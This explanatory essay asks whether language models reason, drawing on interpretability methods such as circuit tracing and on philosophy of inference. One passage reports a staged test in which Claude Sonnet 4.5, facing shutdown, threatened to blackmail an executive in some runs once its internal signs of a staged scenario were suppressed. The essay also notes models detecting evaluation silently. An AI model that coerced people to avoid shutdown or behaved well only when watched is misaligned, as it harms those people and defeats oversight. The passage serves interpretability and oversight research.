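# When Evidence From Inside a Language Model Justifies Saying That It Reasons

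## What does it mean to look for reasoning inside a language model?

A language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word and adding it. For a long time, people who argued about whether language models reason had only the text the models wrote as evidence. Researchers can now also read and change some of the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. They often describe what they find as reasoning, planning or thinking.

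The AI model Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", according to *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary by Claude's developer, Anthropic, of its own research. A model could produce this answer in at least three ways. It could have memorised the ending because its training text contained this sentence or a close variant. It could rely on a loose association, since passages about webs and legs tend to contain the number 8, without needing to represent any animal. Or it could go from "spins webs" to "spider", and then from "spider" to 8, without writing "spider".

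"Spider" would then be an intermediate step, a result that appears in neither the question nor the answer but is needed to get from one to the other. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, uses almost the same sentence as its example of a two-hop question, one that needs a single unstated step. Of the three routes, only the one with an unspoken step resembles what people ordinarily call reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from each other.

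All three routes print "8", so checking the answer cannot settle a dispute about which one the model took. More generally, many algorithms can solve the same task, and success at the task does not show which one a model uses. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call this a common motivation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their causal mechanisms. A model can also use more than one route at once. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report that a model used a two-step route and a shortcut side by side when it named the capital of the state containing Dallas.

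### From tokens to features

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. "Legs" might be one token, while a rarer word might be three or four. At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper behind the 2026 summary, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the start, the list at "webs" holds little more than the identity of that token.

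Each layer then adds to the list in turn. The small Google model that *J-Space* uses for its demonstration has 34 layers. Attention, one component of a layer, moves information between positions, so the list at the final word "is" can include information about webs and legs. The other main component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works within one position at a time. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "8" gets the highest score. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. It predicts one token, so generating a twenty-token sentence takes twenty passes.

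If there is an unspoken "spider", it must be somewhere in those lists of numbers, though not necessarily in any single one. The individual units of an MLP, its neurons, typically respond to many unrelated things. Researchers suspect that this is partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept across many of them, an arrangement known as superposition. So they look for features, directions in the model's internal activity that they take to represent something. A "spider" feature would be a pattern across the whole list, strong when spiders matter to the text and weak otherwise. The literature also uses "feature" for the thing represented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge itself, and Williams and colleagues complain that writers switch between the two meanings. Only the internal direction is something a researcher can find in a network and edit.

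A circuit is a set of features or components, and the causal links between them, that together perform a task. For the spider question, the circuit might run from a "spins webs" feature to a "spider" feature, which combines with a "number of legs" feature to make the answer "8" more likely.

The oldest tool for finding such things is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information out of the internal activity, such as whether a passage concerns a spider. A probe that scores well shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to working out a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could do it, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

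A probe also finds only what its builder thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, which doesn't have that limit, is a network that learns to reconstruct a model's activity from a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. People label the features afterwards by looking at the passages that activate them. A feature that responds to tarantulas, cobwebs and Charlotte from *Charlotte's Web* might be labelled "spider". It is still unclear whether such trained tools find the best units. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

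Probes and autoencoders only observe a model's internal activity, so to test what causes its output, researchers use an intervention, a deliberate change to that activity during a forward pass. They might suppress the "spider" feature and see whether "8" becomes less likely. A swap is a more specific test, which replaces "spider" with "ant" and leaves the rest of the activity alone. If the model were relying on a stored answer or a loose association that bypasses the animal, the swap should not change the answer. If the model uses "spider" to reach the answer, the answer should become 6, as it did when Anthropic tried it.

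### Circuit tracing

A swap tests one step that a researcher already suspects. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a method for discovering such steps. They developed it at Anthropic on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

The method begins with a more readable substitute for the model, which the researchers call the replacement model. In it, a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, takes the place of the MLPs. An autoencoder reconstructs the activity it reads, whereas the transcoder reads the residual stream and is trained to reproduce what the MLPs would have added to it, with a small error and few active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was still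 about 22%.

The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The researchers left out easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, they therefore patch the copy by adding error terms for the remaining differences and fixing its attention patterns to match the original's. The patched copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but this is not evidence that it uses the same mechanism, because the patches guarantee the match.

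The researchers draw an attribution graph from the patched copy. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The strength of an arrow between two features is the sending feature's activity times a connection weight. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active when that input passes a threshold. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes the graph. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. People then group and label the remaining nodes by hand.

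One worked example uses the name of an invented organisation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features for writing its starting word's initial in the right position, then to features for writing "DAG".

So far this is a finding about the replacement. The copy could produce the right token by a different internal route from the original, so the spider problem now applies to the researchers' own tool. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute something different from the model it imitates, and they found a probable example. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement with a separate transcoder for each layer contained Copenhagen and Denmark features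 that kept reinforcing each other. In the cross-layer version, the repeated Copenhagen features collapsed into a single early step, and the graph no longer showed the mutual reinforcement. If the original model does work by mutual reinforcement, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

In the last stage, the researchers therefore go back to the original model and intervene on it. In the acronym case, they reversed the activity of the features for each word in turn. This weakened the features for that word's initial, as the graph predicted, and the features for writing "DA" responded to changes in both "Digital" and "Analytics".

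More general checks gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the graph's estimate of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the earlier feature off. When the researchers made the same change in the patched copy and in the original, the two responded in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but their responses diverged after that as the discrepancies compounded. The individual case studies are also a fairly forgiving test, because the team usually altered whole groups of features together and used whichever layer setting gave the largest effect.

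Interventions on features leave another gap open. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why it moved there. The team asked the model in which year the Second World War ended, with three options, and it chose (B), 1945. The graph led back from "B" to a feature active just after that option's letter. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, which is what anyone looking for reasoning would want to know.

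Lindsey and colleagues, who applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, say that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes, which they call existence proofs. That description seems right, because a well-tested graph is decent evidence that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt but poor evidence of how often the model works that way. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced software for drawing these graphs for openly available models, similarly claims only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

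### Internal steps and written steps

Researchers use circuit tracing to look for steps that a model never writes down. Lindsey and colleagues say that Claude 3.5 Haiku reasons "in its head", by which they mean during the forward pass. They contrast this with a chain of thought, which is text that a model writes before its answer, usually to show its working. For the spider question, a chain of thought might be "The animal that spins webs is a spider, and spiders have eight legs, so the answer is 8."

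In that case the intermediate step is in the text, and each token of it becomes input to later forward passes. This lets a model perform more operations in sequence, because a single pass has a fixed number of layers while written working can go on for thousands of tokens. But evidence of steps in the text is not evidence of steps within a single pass, or vice versa. A model might have arrived at 8 internally before it wrote "spider", in which case the written sentence didn't contribute to the answer. Or the model might depend on the written steps, with each single pass doing very little of the computation.

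Chains of thought started as a prompting trick. In 2022, researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems after seeing worked examples or being told to think step by step. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to produce chains of thought on its own and use them in answering. Quanta Magazine dates reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 in 2024. By May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The word "reasoning" in the name refers to the training and the text the model produces, and doesn't establish what happens inside the model. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell told Quanta that the text "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside.

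### Why the process matters

Someone who only wants correct answers may not care how a model gets them. Mitchell herself cites AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which is useful even though nobody can spell out the statistical associations it relies on. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do. That position is reasonable for a proof or a piece of code, which people can check regardless of where it came from.

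How a model reaches its answers matters more when a user can't check them, because the user then has to judge from past successes whether the next answer will be right, and how well those successes predict it depends on the process that produced them. A stored answer to the spider question helps only with that question and close rewordings of it. A model that first identifies the animal, and knows the relevant facts, should also be able to say how many eyes it has, or how many legs an animal has when a user describes it in a new way.

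Millière and Buckner give an example of the guess going wrong. In 2023, Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard stories that test whether someone understands another person's false belief. When Ullman changed the stories slightly, in ways that still required the same understanding, performance dropped sharply. The inference from the original scores was mistaken because it relied on the assumption that whoever passes the test does so the way children do. GPT-3's age had little to do with that error, though newer models may well pass both versions.

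The other reason is oversight. People who supervise AI systems mostly read what the systems write, and that text may be capturing less of what matters than it used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes monitoring internal activity more urgent.

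Anthropic describes a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, found material it could have used to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never blackmailed the executive. But a method that lists the words an internal state makes the model more likely to say found "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns behind these words and related ones, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. It had apparently behaved well partly because of signs that the scenario was staged.

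A supervisor can act on a reading like that only if the label fits what the pattern does in the model. Some newer tools make this harder to judge because their output is ordinary prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made of two networks. One is trained to turn internal activity into a written description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activity from that description. Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model appeared to notice that it was being evaluated without saying so. The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but it does not explicitly reward faithful ones. The researchers checked their audit findings with independent methods.

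## What would make a computation reasoning and not pattern completion?

When Anthropic replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude, the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model had been using an intermediate step. Whether that amounts to reasoning depends on what reasoning requires, which philosophers disagree about. The strictest accounts require a reasoner to appreciate that the premises support the conclusion, while the loosest require only that one result is used to produce the next. Both distinguish reasoning from pattern completion, which is producing an answer from its resemblance to training examples, without deriving it through intermediate steps.

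### Taking premises to support a conclusion

Someone wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, and she concludes that they are wet. In *What is inference?*, the philosopher Boghossian (2012) asks what makes this an inference and not just three thoughts in a row.

Reasoning requires more than earlier thoughts causing a later one. Boghossian borrows a counterexample from Alvin Plantinga, in which a man sees Aline, drops his coffee in surprise, stains his shirt and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief that he sees Aline helped to cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer the second from the first. Even a direct and regular causal link isn't enough. In a habitual depressive, the thought "I am having so much fun" might immediately and regularly cause the thought that there is so much suffering in the world,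 but that wouldn't be an inference.

Boghossian argues that reasoning requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion for that reason, which doesn't happen in these cases. He calls this requirement the Taking Condition. It helps explain why a mathematician should be troubled to hear that an argument is only inductively strong, while a scientist need not be. They took their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. The condition also explains why an ordinary person can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The step would never lead from truth to falsehood, but without the proof, an ordinary person can't see that the axioms support the theorem.

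If language models have no beliefs, they have no premises to take as support for a conclusion. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that it would follow immediately that models do not reason, though whether they have beliefs is controversial. Boghossian, however, sets out to describe only conscious, voluntary reasoning by a person. He allows that automatic mechanisms below awareness may fully account for the fast, effortless thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, and he still calls that thinking reasoning. A critic who uses the Taking Condition against language models must therefore also argue that only conscious reasoning counts.

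### The tortoise and the rule

The condition runs into a difficulty that Lewis Carroll described in his 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He does not accept (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and lets Achilles add it as a premise, but still does not accept Z. Achilles then has to ask for (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and each premise he adds requires another in the same way.

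Adding premises never gets the Tortoise to the conclusion, because each new premise must be combined with the others, and he won't combine them. So if "taking" means believing that the premises support the conclusion, that belief should not be one more premise. Boghossian considers making it a background belief instead. But a premise differs from a background belief because the thinker bases the conclusion on the premise, and the account was meant to explain basing. The belief would also be too sophisticated for a child who lacks the concept of a premise but can still infer, from a friend's bicycle leaning against a tree, that the friend isn't hiding behind it.

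Carroll's point applies to networks too. Finding a feature in a language model that represents a rule of logic would not be enough to show that the model reasons by that rule, because something in the network would still have to apply it. A network could also have the rule built into its processing without representing it anywhere.

The philosopher John Broome proposed that reasoning is essentially the application of rules. In a manuscript passage that Boghossian quotes, Broome describes reasoning as an operation on contents, in which a thinker runs through the contents of her premises and applies a rule to them to construct a conclusion. The conclusion becomes the content of a new belief or other attitude. Boghossian finds a lot to like in this account. Someone who follows a rule treats the circumstances that trigger it as a reason, so the account satisfies the Taking Condition without a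 separate assumption. Rules also explain why reasoning is general. A person who can draw the conclusion about wet streets can draw one of the same form about exotic space-times that she barely understands.

But the regress returns when Boghossian asks what following a rule involves. Take the rule "answer any email that calls for an answer immediately". To follow it, and not merely happen to comply, a person seems to need to represent the rule, notice that an email has arrived and infer that she must answer. If every inference requires following a rule and following a rule always requires an inference, nobody could ever make a first inference.

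Boghossian also rejects the obvious reply that following a rule is just being disposed to act in line with it, because dispositions are finite while rules cover infinitely many cases, and because a rule is supposed to explain why someone has the disposition. He ends up treating rule-following as a notion that can't be analysed further. This may be right about people, but it gives an experimenter nothing to look for in a network.

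Other philosophers have objected to the condition itself. Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian, observes that people also infer from suppositions, or from claims they think are false, to see where they lead. On this view, inferring is a movement between propositions that only sometimes ends in a belief. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people gain by inference, and that an account of inference doesn't need it. In later work, Boghossian himself says that the rain example seems to involve no taking state, although an adult would be capable of one. He had introduced the Taking Condition with that example, so this is a considerable retreat, and it suggests that the condition applies to careful reasoning rather than to all reasoning.

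### Thinner accounts

Millière and Buckner describe several less demanding accounts, whose defenders want to include unconscious reasoning and the reasoning of animals but still need to separate inference from association. Nicholas Shea does so by asking whether a computation depends on its subject matter. A model that has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has a disposition that works only for that phrase. By contrast, modus ponens, the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", works the same way whatever P and Q are about.

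For Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, even the most basic inference also requires representations with a sentence-like structure and a logical rule that tends to preserve truth. Buckner's earlier work sets a less demanding minimum, which allows mental maps, judgements of similarity and rules of thumb, as long as the procedures generalise. For a language model, this would mean that structure-sensitive procedures, and not just memorised pairs of inputs and outputs, guide its internal transitions.

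The least demanding accounts require only that a computation have linked intermediate steps. Researchers who trace circuits seem to have something like this in mind when they write that a model reasons "in its head". Such an account is easy to test, but it wrongly counts Plantinga's coffee example as reasoning, because seeing Aline, spilling the coffee and noticing the stain are also linked steps. The account needs a further condition about content, so that "spider" leads to "eight legs" because of what spiders are like.

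That condition can't be so strict that people fail it. People accept invalid syllogisms more readily when the conclusion is believable. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found similar errors in language models. They also cite a study by Kim and colleagues suggesting that models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the logical conclusion is implausible. This looks like a mixture of general procedures and specific associations, much like human reasoning.

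### A machine that looks up every reply

All these accounts make reasoning depend on how a system reaches its answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block constructed a counterexample to an obvious alternative, the view that a system is intelligent if it would respond sensibly to anything anyone might type.

Block imagines every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. Programmers with unlimited patience pick out the strings that read as a conversation in which at least one party always replies sensibly, and they record these on tape for a machine. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine prints the fourth sentence of a string that begins A, B, C. The machine responds sensibly whatever the interrogator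 types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of any clever reply it gives, such as a pun.

Nobody could build this machine, because it would have to store more strings than there are particles in the universe. Block starts from an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes arbitrarily that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation, which gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, strings. He argues that this doesn't matter, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible machine can refute such a claim. A defender of the claim could amend the definition of intelligence to require that the system avoid this explosion in search. But Block's opponents would then be conceding, as he wanted, that intelligence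 depends on what happens inside the system.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of his machine, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This seems hard to defend, since Block stipulates that the machine replies sensibly to every possible input. But he shows only that at least one kind of process doesn't qualify as intelligent. He doesn't require intelligent systems to work as people do, and he would count Martians with quite different psychological mechanisms as intelligent. He admits that he can't say what "richness" of processing the machine lacks.

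Language models are not lookup machines in Block's sense. Millière and Buckner note that models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and that their capacity to memorise is limited. Present-day sceptics usually suspect something subtler, such as interpolation between memorised examples, or what Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval". Block also imagined a similar hybrid, which has a fairly small store of conversations and uses tricks for everything else, such as picking out a keyword and turning it into a question. The objection that a lookup table would have to be too large does not apply to this hybrid. To detect one, researchers would have to find out how a system organises its information.

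### Thirty answers or one shared state

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies worked out a way to draw a similar distinction for knowledge of language. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred simple sentences. One theory of what the sentences mean has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. Another has twenty, one for each name and predicate, and derives the meaning of each sentence from two of them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so we can't tell which one a speaker tacitly knows from a list of the sentences they understand.

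According to Wright (1986), Evans answers that tacit knowledge consists of dispositions, and that the correct theory must fit the causal structure of the physical states behind them. Loss and learning can reveal that structure. If a speaker who forgets one name stops understanding all ten sentences that contain it, and no others, the twenty-axiom theory describes the speaker better. Davies added that revision can also be evidence, since someone who changes her mind about what a predicate means should change her understanding of every sentence that contains it together.

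The same test works for the spider. Suppose a system can answer three questions about each of ten animals: how many legs it has, whether it lays eggs and whether it has a backbone. Each question identifies the animal by a description, such as "the animal that spins webs". One system stores thirty separate answers in a table. Another uses the description to reach a state for the animal, so a single "spider" state feeds all three spider answers. Nobody could tell the two systems apart in normal use, but they behave differently when someone alters them.

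| Change | Table of thirty answers | One shared state for each animal |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to one table entry or one animal state | One answer goes wrong | Three answers about the same animal go wrong together, and the other 27 survive |
| A new description of the spider | Needs three new entries | Needs one new link |
| Replacing "spider" with "ant" | Takes a separate edit for each answer that differs | One edit brings in all of the ant's answers |

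The shared state also reduces how much the system has to store when it handles many descriptions. With four descriptions for each animal, the table needs 4 × 10 × 3 = 120 entries. The structured system needs 40 links from descriptions to animals and 30 from animals to answers, or 70 in total.

Damage is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. If three table entries were stored next to each other in memory, one accident could erase them all. Damage to a neural network might also spoil a group of answers for reasons unrelated to spiders, because each neuron typically contributes to many features. Losing a single answer doesn't rule out a shared state either, because the damage could have hit the link between "spider" and its number of legs. Replacement is stronger evidence, because accidental damage to a table would not produce a complete set of correct answers about ants. Anthropic's swap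 changed the number of legs, and the test here would be whether the same swap also changes the answers to other questions about the animal.

Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge in this sense. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have it, because features of their architecture satisfy his constraints of semantic description, syntactic structure and causal systematicity. Causal systematicity requires that answers sharing a pattern have a common cause. A model whose architecture allows shared states could have one for spiders, but only experiments on the trained model can establish that it does. Even a shared state might be linked to its answers only by association, so finding one is evidence of organised knowledge but not yet of inference.

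### Does the word fit language models?

Højer (2025) argues in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that the standard definitions of reasoning don't fit what transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) do. The definitions he collects mostly describe thinking about something logically and systematically. He complains that researchers in language processing now use "reasoning" for a format of output, the written chain of thought, rather than for a logical process.

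Højer treats a model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that takes a context x and returns a probability for each possible next token. The prediction depends only on the last L tokens, where L is the most the model can read at once. Training fits κ to the patterns in a body of text. Neither the training objective nor the architecture forces κ to obey logic, so any logical behaviour is an approximate regularity that the model learned from its data.

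Højer proposes two measures of how good the approximation is. If t rewords a context without changing its logic, the model's predictions before and after should differ by at most a small ε. If a rule of inference leads from x to y, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. He thinks good scores would still show only that the kernel is stable. He recommends replacing "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistical sense of prediction from data.

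This argument is flawed because the kernel describes only behaviour. It specifies the probability of each output for each input, but not how the system computes them. The table of thirty answers and the system with a "spider" state have the same kernel, so the kernel can't show which of them a model resembles. A conventional theorem-proving program with limited memory could also be described by a kernel, with probabilities of 0 and 1. Højer acknowledges that a model's kernel is implicit and asks whether the complexity of the underlying operations should change the verdict, but for anyone interested in process, the verdict depends on those operations.

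His appeal to training is no stronger. Developers first train a model to predict tokens, and Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that predicting tokens is all the model does. A training objective shapes a model but doesn't fully describe the result. The lack of a guarantee that a model will be logically consistent also proves little, since people aren't guaranteed to be consistent either.

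The second measure also has a technical flaw. Suppose the context contains "it rained", "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "if it rained, the river is high". Modus ponens leads to two conclusions, and at least one of them must get a probability of one half or less as the model's next statement, so even a perfect reasoner would score badly. Højer's complaint about usage still holds, because a step-by-step format is poor evidence of a step-by-step process.

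Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, take the opposite side. They focus on reasoning models, which imitate a person thinking out loud but also build on the text they have produced, try different routes and correct some of their own mistakes. They conclude from the problems models solve this way that imitating the process of reasoning can itself be a form of reasoning, one that reaches a human level without being human-like. They concede, among other things, that these models don't understand or know things in a philosophically demanding sense, and that a lack of grounding and common sense makes their reasoning brittle.

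Whether an imitation is an instance of the real thing depends on what it imitates. A simulated addition really adds two numbers, although a simulated fire burns nothing. Reasoning is plausibly more like addition, provided that the simulation reproduces the relations between the steps and not only their appearance. Kempt and Lavie argue from what models achieve and how their text develops, but neither shows whether a model reproduces those relations. Block's machine also produces replies that depend on its earlier ones, and with a large enough tape it could print false starts and corrections. Millière and Buckner cite some direct evidence that appearances mislead here. In work by Stechly and colleagues, models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical traces, so a trace can be useful without being a valid derivation.

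### Is the contrast a dichotomy?

Despite its title, *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, by Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), treats the two as ends of a spectrum, whereas both sides of that dispute assume that a system either reasons or matches patterns. A model's position on the spectrum depends on how far back in the text the next token's dependencies reach. Models learn to work step by step when a short stretch of recent text is enough to determine the valid continuations, and rely on recognising patterns in the text as a whole when determining them requires a great deal of earlier context.

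The researchers make this precise with a de Bruijn graph. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and c the number of recent tokens that matter. Each node is a string of c tokens. An arrow leads from one string to another if dropping the oldest token and adding a new one at the end turns the first string into the second. With a vocabulary of two tokens and c = 4, there are 16 nodes and 32 possible arrows. A written solution is a path from a starting string to an answer. The researchers remove the arrows that would let a path return to a node it has already visited.

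There are far fewer arrows than paths, just as a small road network allows a huge number of journeys. The paper proves that if there are E arrows, a learner who sees complete paths at random needs, on average, at most E/ε of them to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths. A path counts as covered when each of its arrows has appeared in some sample. Intuitively, few paths use an arrow that the samples keep missing. Short examples can also be enough for long problems. In one family of these graphs, with 100 tokens and c = 4, paths of at most nine steps can cover every arrow, while the longest path has at least 388 steps.

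Small transformers behaved much as the theory predicts. The training they needed grew in proportion to the number of arrows, and some could reproduce more than 95% of the paths after training on as few as one in a hundred billion of them.

Nadgir and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations. One version wrote out the current equation after every operation, so each step depended only on recent text. Another listed its operations without writing the updated equations. The version that wrote equations reached 97.3% accuracy. The version that only listed operations reached 58.7%, barely above the 56.4% of a version that gave its answer with no working. Without interference, the version that only listed operations reached 16.6% of its correct answers through incorrect steps, while the version that wrote equations never did.

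Next, the researchers sometimes replaced an operation in the model's working with a random one. A solver that follows its steps has to notice and undo the random operation. At the highest rate of replacement, the model that wrote out every equation got 190 problems right, while the model that wrote out none got 428. The second model was more robust because its answer hardly depended on its working. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, models that frequently wrote equations tended to solve the new one, as expected if they were using the written text. So a drop in accuracy when the written steps are changed is good evidence that those steps affect the answer.

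Larger models also seem to rely on recent text. When Qwen3-14B could see only the original question and its 70 most recent tokens, it kept three quarters of its usual accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although correct solutions ran to more than 990 tokens. With 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, it got nothing right.

These results support the idea of a spectrum, but the scale measures how local the dependence is, which is not quite the same as reasoning. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", the standard example of mere association, takes very little context. By contrast, a mathematician who uses a lemma from thirty pages earlier is reasoning over a long distance.

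The individual arrows may be memorised too. In one experiment, the researchers disguised the graph by giving tokens different meanings at different positions, which hid the structure without destroying it. The transformers needed as many examples as the larger, disguised graph required, so they had apparently learned particular transitions rather than the general pattern behind them. A chain of such transitions would be reasoning on an account that requires only linked steps, but on Shea's account it might contain no inference.

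A computation can be both pattern completion and reasoning. A system can complete a familiar pattern at each step and combine the steps to solve a problem it has never seen. People do this when they use memorised times tables to do long multiplication.

### Five graded conditions

Several conditions that evidence can meet separately are more useful than a single dividing line. They run roughly from least to most demanding, but evidence can meet a later condition without meeting every earlier one. For example, a state might serve many purposes through loose associations, and a valid step might serve only one purpose.

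1. The system represents an intermediate step. Some internal state reliably carries the information "spider" when a question describes a spider without naming it. A lookup from the question straight to the answer has no such state.

2. The system uses the step. Changing the state changes the answer in the way that its content predicts, so that replacing "spider" with "ant" gives 6 and not just a worse answer about spiders.

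3. The same step serves many operations. One "spider" state feeds the questions about legs, eggs and backbones, as the Evans and Davies test requires, and replacing it changes all the relevant answers. This rules out a collection of separate routes that each happen to pass through something resembling a spider.

4. The transitions respect what follows from what. The system goes from "spider" to "eight legs" because the one supports the other, and it would draw the corresponding conclusion from new or false premises. If a story stipulates that spiders have ten legs, the answer within the story should be 10. Boghossian's depressive fails here, however regular his thoughts are. A system can meet this condition to a degree, as people do when a believable conclusion sometimes leads them astray.

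5. The system treats its premises as reasons. At the least, it should withdraw a conclusion on learning that a premise it depended on is false, unless it has other grounds, and keep the conclusion on learning something irrelevant. Asking the system for its reasons is not enough. Boghossian considers the idea that a person's reasons are whatever she would cite if someone asked, and he rejects it because a reason must have helped to produce the conclusion, which no later statement can bring about. For anyone who also agrees with him that following a rule is a conscious act with no further analysis, even good results on tests of this kind would leave the fifth condition open.

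## At which level of description is reasoning found, and what does arithmetic show?

A system that goes from "spider" to "eight legs" follows some procedure, but whether the step is correct depends on how many legs spiders have. The five conditions draw on both facts about the procedure and facts about the subject matter. The neuroscientist David Marr separated the two and used addition to explain the distinction. His example is useful here because researchers have since examined how several networks add.

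### Three descriptions of a cash register

Marr describes a supermarket cash register at three levels in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, a chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*. The top level covers what the register computes and why. The register adds, and Marr derives why it should add from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, paying for them in two piles shouldn't change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Those constraints define addition, so a register that multiplied prices would be computing the wrong thing even if it ran without faults.

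The middle level describes how the register represents numbers and the algorithm it uses to add them. With Arabic numerals, it can add the rightmost digits first and carry when their sum is more than 9. For 36 + 59, it adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, for a total of 95. Roman numerals would need a different algorithm, and even Arabic numerals allow several. The bottom level describes the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm as the register, which runs it on wires and transistors.

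Marr thought the levels constrain each other only loosely. He gave the most weight to the top level, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. But he also observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways near their limits. Such evidence led him to reject his own first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes.

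Of the three levels, the algorithm is the one people argue about when they ask whether a language model reasons, and the basic facts about these models leave it out. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that researchers know the hardware, the series of matrix multiplications that turns input into output, and the training objective, but still fail to predict much of what models can do. They fail because these facts don't describe how a model does any particular task. A model's procedures run on matrix multiplications, as many different programs run on one processor. Developers train a model to predict the next token, but when it correctly completes "36 + 59 =", the function it computes is addition.

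### Same answers and same procedure

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted to know when a computer program explains a person's thinking rather than only imitating the results. In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) calls two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires them to go through the same cognitive states under the same rules. He imagines two theories that make the same correct predictions of how long people take to respond. One calculates the time from an equation, and the other bases it on the number of operations the mind performs. Psychologists would prefer the second.

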